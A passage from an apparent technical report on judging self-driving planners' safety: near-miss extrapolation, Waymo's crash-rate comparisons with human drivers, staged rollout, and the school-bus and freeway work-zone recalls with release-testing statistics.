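where the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ come from fitting the recorded near misses. Take $\sigma$ = 0.3 seconds. If $\xi$ is close to 0, one near miss in 148 ends in a crash. If $\xi$ is −0.1, it is one in 1,024, and at −0.2 the formula says that crashes are impossible. With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.09, so the data can't tell these three answers apart.

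The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This may not hold for an optimistic planner, whose near misses end safely because the oncoming driver brakes. Its crashes come from a different process, in which the driver doesn't brake. A planner that fails to detect a motorcycle may hit it with no earlier near misses. If the near misses come from a simulator whose drivers brake too readily, the fitted tail will also underestimate the risk of a crash. Near misses are more useful for comparing two software versions on the same junctions, where a rise in short gaps is a warning even if nobody can estimate how many deaths it implies.

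### Comparison with an attentive driver

A reference-driver model is another substitute for crash counts. Waymo's model, NIEON, represents a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It brakes or steers after a human response time, and engineers compare its crashes and impact speeds with those of the ADS.

In reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative about emergency driving, because software that obeys speed limits and red lights will never start many of the initiators' crashes.

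In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 27 km/h to below 10 km/h. In Waymo's model, an attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 22 km/h (HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*, citing Reuters). But a car that approached at 25 km/h and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just in time. The comparison shows that the software reacted well, but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

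Nor can the model supply a human crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in this attentive state.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest published record of driving without a human in the driver's seat, at 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below use exact Poisson limits for the crash counts and ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark.

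| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |

These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's count, not for errors in the benchmark, which are probably the greater source of uncertainty for the larger counts.

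Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Crash risk varies within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles but only 1.9 crashes per million vehicle miles, so counting crashes would understate how often human drivers crash.

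NHTSA also estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

### Peer-reviewed and independent studies

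Waymo's own researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, with results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The current figures apply the same method to newer data. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have also compared insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with recent car models, so little of the difference comes from Waymo's cars being newer. Waymo lists the earlier claims study, at 3.8 million miles, as peer-reviewed and the 25.3-million-mile study as under review.

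The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

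The estimated reduction in a city depends heavily on the human benchmark. The IIHS study found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90%. Waymo's injury rate there is close to its average, at 0.67 per million miles, but its estimate for human drivers is 6.71, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The two analyses use different years and types of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. Any reduction quoted for one city should therefore be accompanied by both the Waymo and human rates. In Austin, the IIHS study found a Waymo rate 4% above the human rate, but that result is based on only about 555,000 miles (Collision Repair Mag), too few to support a conclusion.

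### The dispute over the comparison

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo replies that its benchmark covers the same areas and also excludes freeways. This answers the objection for city streets, but the results provide no evidence about motorways, rural roads or snow. The weighting also can't correct for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

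Robotaxi companies report collisions that are far more minor than those human drivers report, which makes robotaxis look worse in a raw count. Filtering the reports can make them look better, because researchers have to rely on descriptions the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all US operators. Among crashes where the company had named a police agency in another field, the model classified 47% as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of descriptions and could have missed some crashes in the same way, but they would have had to miss two out of three to erase the difference between robotaxis and human drivers.

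About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, with nobody inside to hurt, which complicates the injury figures. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Among occupied robotaxis the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its injury counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports Waymo's claim that empty cars can't explain most of its reduction in injury crashes.

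Waymo employees chose the methods and wrote most of the studies. The company publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study reached a similar conclusion using its own, stricter definition, but it still had to use mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

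Waymo compares its crash rate with the average human driver's, a benchmark Streetsblog USA considers far too low. Waymo says that this comparison shows its effect on today's roads, and that data on sober or attentive drivers' mileage are lacking. The choice of benchmark matters less for Waymo, whose reduction in injury crashes is about 82%, than it would for a company claiming 20%. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Waymo would lose its advantage only if their rate were about 18% of the average or less.

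### Whether anyone can judge deaths yet

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then fatally hit by another vehicle, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's Phoenix service. After the period covered by the 271 million miles, a man in Dallas died when another car knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). Other road users started both crashes, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include them, as it does for human drivers.

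At the national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles. If Waymo's count were two, the 95% interval would run from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice it. The national figure is also a poor benchmark, because it includes rural roads and motorways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has too few miles to report a separate result on fatalities. The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since the same crashes usually cause both, but 3 crashes against 58 can't establish how much lower.

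### Tesla and the Chinese operators

IIHS notes that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for any other operator. Tesla publishes miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software, but a person supervises those cars and may prevent a crash, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in its 2025 federal filings as confidential, so outsiders cannot apply the IIHS method to them.

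Baidu and other Chinese operators announce rides and kilometres, but China has no public file like the US one that lists each robotaxi crash. Without a crash count for the same driving, these distances can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

Jang's method compares types of crashes instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need the missing mileage data. It can include every company that files US crash reports, though its comparison ends in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxi service began. It also doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same share of each type.

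### What a fleet's record reveals about its planner

Some of these results are relevant to optimism bias, which should show up as crashes while turning across oncoming traffic. In Jang's comparison, the share of crashes that happened during such turns was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% below the benchmark of 404. The federal reports don't allow a direct check of how accurately the language model identified turning crashes, but Waymo's count doesn't depend on that model. Together, the two results are good evidence that Waymo's cars don't often turn into gaps that are too short.

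Over-caution would instead show up as other drivers running into cars that brake for no reason. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second reduction is smaller, as expected, because a planner has less control over the driver behind. The 40% figure gives no sign that unnecessary braking has raised the overall risk, but it doesn't measure needless waiting.

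However, Waymo's crash record reflects the whole service, not only the planner. The company chooses the routes and can avoid a difficult turn, remote staff can help when the car's software can't handle a situation, and the run-time check can stop a bad plan before anyone is in danger. If that check catches 99 errors in 100, the planner could be making 100 times as many dangerous decisions as the crash record shows. To judge the planner, an assessor needs to know how often the check overruled it and which gaps in traffic it proposed to enter at each turn, including those the car never entered. Waymo publishes neither. Another company that adopts a similar planner can't assume it will have the same crash rate, because its own roads, sensors and checks will determine how many of the planner's errors lead to crashes.

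## Releasing in stages and monitoring the fleet

A company with a new planner therefore has to gather evidence on its own roads. It usually does this in stages that each give the planner more control and remove a safeguard. Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because each retraining can introduce new faults. Waymo's experience with stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes shows that failures can continue after a correction seems complete.

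### From shadow mode to a wider ODD

| Stage | What it can show | What it hides | Halt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the planner runs in the car, but a person or an older planner drives | Computing delays, sensor faults, errors in prediction, the gaps the planner would accept | How others would react to its plans, and whether it recovers from its own mistakes | It proposes gaps below the limit, or its plans arrive late |
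| Safety driver: the planner drives, and a person can take over | How others react to the car | What would have happened after each takeover | The person prevents a collision that the run-time check missed |
| Driverless service in a small ODD | How the planner, fallback and remote staff work together | Rare failures, and planner errors that the check or remote staff corrected | The car hits a person, or drives on where it must stay stopped |
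| Wider ODD | Performance in the new conditions | Faults in the new conditions, if the company reports only fleet-wide averages | A failure recurs after a correction |

Before a stage begins, while the team has no results to defend, it should write down what would trigger a halt. A halt can be limited to one manoeuvre, road type or software release, as long as it covers every situation in which the fault could occur.

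Restricting the ODD is also much faster than retraining. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the software remedy (NHTSA).

### Why shadow mode can't show how others would react

In shadow mode, the planner receives live sensor data and produces a trajectory in every cycle, but the car doesn't follow it. If $Y(a)$ is what happens after action $a$, the recording contains one outcome and the team needs another:

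$$\text{recorded: } Y(a_{\text{driver}}) \qquad \text{needed: } Y(a_{\text{planner}})$$

The recording shows the outcome of the planner's chosen action only when the driver chose the same action. The team most wants to know that outcome when the two disagree, and the recording doesn't contain it.

Suppose a human driver waits to turn because an oncoming car is three seconds away at 50 km/h, but the planner would have turned. In the recording, the oncoming car passes at a steady speed because nothing was in its way. Adding the planner's turn to the recording may produce a collision that the oncoming driver would have avoided by braking. The team could simulate that driver's response, but a simulated driver who brakes too readily would make the planner look safer than it is.

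Some requirements don't depend on the other driver's response. The three-second gap is shorter than the 3.8 seconds the EU limit requires at this speed, so the proposed turn fails whatever the oncoming driver would have done. Shadow mode is therefore a cheap and safe way to count short gaps.

Running the planner in shadow mode while a human drives is a poor way to find errors that build up over time. Each planning cycle starts from wherever the human has driven the car, so a planner that would drift towards the kerb never gets there. The copycat problem also makes the planner seem to agree with the human more than it does. Once the human starts braking, the planner's input shows the car slowing, and it may propose braking for that reason alone. The team should therefore compare plans from just before the human reacted.

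If the human drives slowly, a Decision Transformer is left with a high remaining target return and may propose driving faster than if it had been in control from the start.

### With a safety driver, and without one

Testing with a safety driver lets the team observe how other road users respond to the planner's actions. The usual measure of performance is how often the driver takes over, but that also depends on the driver. A nervous driver intervenes early, while one who has watched the planner succeed for weeks may intervene too late. A falling takeover rate can therefore mean that the planner has improved or that the drivers have become complacent.

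Measuring how hard other drivers brake is more useful for detecting optimism bias than counting takeovers. If an oncoming driver has to brake harder than 3 m/s² on a dry road, the turn broke the EU limit even if the safety driver did nothing. Optimistic turns often force other drivers to brake this hard without prompting a takeover.

Without a safety driver, the company depends on the fallback and remote staff, so it should start with few cars and a small ODD. In California, it needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which differ between pilot services that charge no fares and paid services (CPUC, 2026).

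A wider ODD can mean new conditions or only a larger area. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) changes only the geographic areas and leaves the other conditions as the DMV approved them in March 2025. Another city may still have unfamiliar junctions and drivers who yield less often. The team should report results for the added area separately until it has enough data to judge that area alone.

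### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two requirements began to conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025.

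The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In some encounters, the software classified the waiting car as a possible obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The obstruction feature existed before the release, but this behaviour appeared only with the new predictions.

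Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company issued a correction outside its normal release schedule and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

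NHTSA opened an inquiry in October after an incident in Georgia. It considered earlier incidents likely, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the correction. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

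On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the events along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software. Waymo told Axios it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

### Incidents after the school-bus correction

One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*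 (2026).

The planner had made the right choice, but the procedure for getting help led to the wrong one, so a test of the planner alone would have missed this failure. A safer design would let one employee's answer make the car more careful, but require a second person to confirm any answer that overrides a possible school-bus signal. This would cause some needless waiting.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified took place after the recall's completion date of 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

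The correction may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry. If schools were open for 37 weeks of that later period, equal numbers of incidents before and after the correction would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. Waymo's weekly mileage also grew, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. But the cars still passed stopped buses, so the correction was incomplete. Waymo has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, though that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

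### What a regression test would have needed

A regression test checks whether a new release has broken something that worked before. With the faulty release, the car often stopped correctly for a school bus and then moved again, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault in those cases. The test has to continue until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm.

The choice of scenes also matters, because random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare fault. Waymo's safety chief said in a January 2026 statement that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If there were 2,000 a week in the autumn of 2025, the cars had 14,000 encounters over the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, or about 1,200 per citation. A random sample of 100 encounters would have had only an 8% chance of including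 one that led to a citation. The true chance of including a violation was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

A team that knows how its software works can identify which features to retest after a change. The new release changed the predictions, so the team should have retested every feature that uses them, including the one meant to avoid obstruction. In simulation, engineers could make the bus seem about to move, or put another priority vehicle behind the ego vehicle, and check whether the ego vehicle stays still. With an end-to-end network, engineers can't list which features use which predictions, so they have to repeat all the behavioural tests.

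### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, fail to recognise the work zone, or both. A better detector would help a car that didn't recognise the work zone, but a car that recognised it and entered to avoid another hazard would need different priorities. The filing doesn't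 list how many of the cars had each fault.

The new software was meant to correct both and to slow the car when it detected a possible work zone. Waymo also expanded what remote staff could do if a car entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix and only for riders approved from an interest list, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo said it had used simulation and testing during the pause and would monitor the return closely (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*).

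On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) attributes these dates to a DMV spokesperson. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the car with their own vehicles, and the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

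On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into places where people were working. The DMV told KQED that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo stopped public freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. It continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

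Waymo has since begun another recall, of about 4,500 vehicles, after counting 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three were on 9 November, three days after the company changed where its cars could drive in order to avoid closures. In late November, the California restriction was still in force and there was no date for a return (Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*).

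### Why the work-zone corrections didn't hold

Entries continued after the operational measures in April, the new software in June and the route changes on 6 November. Some corrections seem to have been too narrow. The April cases involved signs at ramps, and those in May involved cones beside an open lane. The June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. As Waymo described it, that improvement might not have applied on Interstate 280, where officers were holding traffic back so that others could clear debris.

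Traffic breaks and unusual closures are rare in ordinary recordings, so a planner trained mainly on normal traffic may try to overtake a slow police car. Waymo hasn't said whether this happened or what its training data contained, so the cause remains uncertain. A team can still prepare by building varied test scenes around each failure, with missing cones, contradictory signs, lorries carrying arrow boards, and officers who weave across the lanes. It should keep some of these scenes out of training to check whether the planner has learned the general rule or only the examples.

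The team also needs data from enough real closures before returning the cars to service. A corrected planner that still enters one closure in 50 would have a 55% chance of handling 30 in a row without entering any. By the rule of three, the team would need about 150 different closures without an entry to show that the rate is below one in 50. Neither the recall filing nor Waymo's statements about the return give the number of closures the updated cars had encountered.

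The failures came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November, so a hundred cars passing the same closure would not count as a hundred independent tests. Once one car has entered a closure, the company should route every other car away from that stretch within minutes, without waiting for an engineer to find the cause.

### A good average and a repeated failure

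Waymo points out that the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It has called such problems largely isolated and says its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also provides more than half a million trips a week, so a few alarming videos can give a misleading impression of a typical ride.

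The 95% figure is strong evidence about city streets, but Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Federal data has the same problem. When Waymo filed the June recall, the data showed four incidents on or near Phoenix freeways and none involving work zones, although the recall report lists six entries into work zones there.

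Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the danger. Eleven entries between 1 October and 9 November, at roughly four million miles a week, come to about one every two million miles. If one entry in 100 seriously injured a worker, adding that risk to Waymo's existing rate would lower the 95% reduction to about 93%. The fleet would still look far safer than human drivers, even though road workers faced a hazard the company already knew about.

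California was right to treat the repeated entries as a separate problem. It restricted freeway driving and let the rest of the service continue, which fits the evidence better than a complete ban or a decision based on the overall crash rate.

### California's 2026 rules and the duty to report

The DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026. The rules let the agency impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations (Freedom Bunker). Emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter. Cars already inside must leave, and a violation can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The rules also add stricter readiness criteria for permits, standards for remote staff and wider data reporting, according to a DMV announcement in Sierra Daily News.

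An exclusion zone suits a fire or a crime scene that lasts for hours. It is less useful for a police traffic break, which moves along the road and may end within minutes, so the car still has to recognise what the officers are doing.

To get its freeway permission back, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), the DMV has published no pass mark or timetable. A useful submission would report the number of different closures tested, the failures among them and the results on scenes the developers hadn't seen.

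Federal reporting works best for crashes. After its car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the report required by the agency's Standing General Order on 28 January (NHTSA). The order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Regulators learned of many school-bus incidents from a school district whose buses carry cameras, but few work zones have similar cameras.

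For the fleet monitoring that the UN rules will require, a company with a learned planner should log every short gap, every time another driver was forced to stop, every intervention by the run-time check and every answer from remote staff that changed the plan. Engineers can then look for a rise in these events after a new release, before one causes a crash.

### Deciding whether a retrained planner may replace the old one

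The team should test both planners in the same scenes, with the same simulated behaviour from other road users. Suppose it runs 10,000 scenes:

| | New planner passes | New planner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner passes | 9,900 | 40 |
| Old planner fails | 50 | 10 |

The old planner fails in 60 scenes and the new one in 50. The new planner handles 50 scenes that the old one failed, but fails in 40 that the old one handled. If the planners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the totals don't show that the new planner is better. If 25 of the 40 new failures are unprotected turns, the team should reject the release until it understands why, even if the other results improved.

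Separate limits for each manoeuvre stop better driving on motorways from offsetting worse driving at junctions. But with 50 manoeuvre categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, two or three will fail by chance on average. The team should repeat the failed tests with new scenes, using a rule it wrote beforehand, rather than discard the inconvenient results.

Next, the new planner can run in shadow mode on cars that the old planner drives. Engineers review cases where the two planners' decisions differ, especially where the new one would have turned earlier or stopped waiting. If these look acceptable, the company can install the new release on a small, randomly chosen part of the fleet. Both releases then drive in the same areas and weather, so comparing them is fairer than comparing this month with last month.

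A small release is a weak test for rare events. Suppose the old planner has two serious near misses per million miles. If 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week gets the new release, those cars take ten weeks to cover two million miles, in which the old planner would have had four near misses on average. The team has to choose how many should stop the release:

| Halt at | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | Chance of a halt if the rate doubled |
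|---|---|---|
| 9 near misses | 2% | 41% |
| 7 near misses | 11% | 69% |

The lower threshold is better here because a needless halt wastes some time, while a missed fault reaches the whole fleet. But the lower threshold still misses a doubling almost a third of the time.

Measuring events that happen often gives an answer much sooner than counting crashes. Suppose the old planner accepts a gap within half a second of the EU limit in 2% of turns, and the new one does so in 3%. Over 5,000 turns each, that is 100 turns against 150, a difference of more than three standard errors. This is clear evidence that the new planner accepts tight gaps more often, even if neither planner has crashed.

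The new planner may replace the old one if it passes every test based on a known failure, stays within the limit for each manoeuvre, and shows no unexplained change in gaps or interventions during the small release. The company also needs a way to limit the harm if it has missed something. One option is to return to the previous release, provided that release has no known fault. Even the urgent school-bus correction took 12 days to reach all of Waymo's cars. During those days, Waymo could have kept its cars away from stopped school buses without a new planner by suspending service near schools when pupils arrive and leave.
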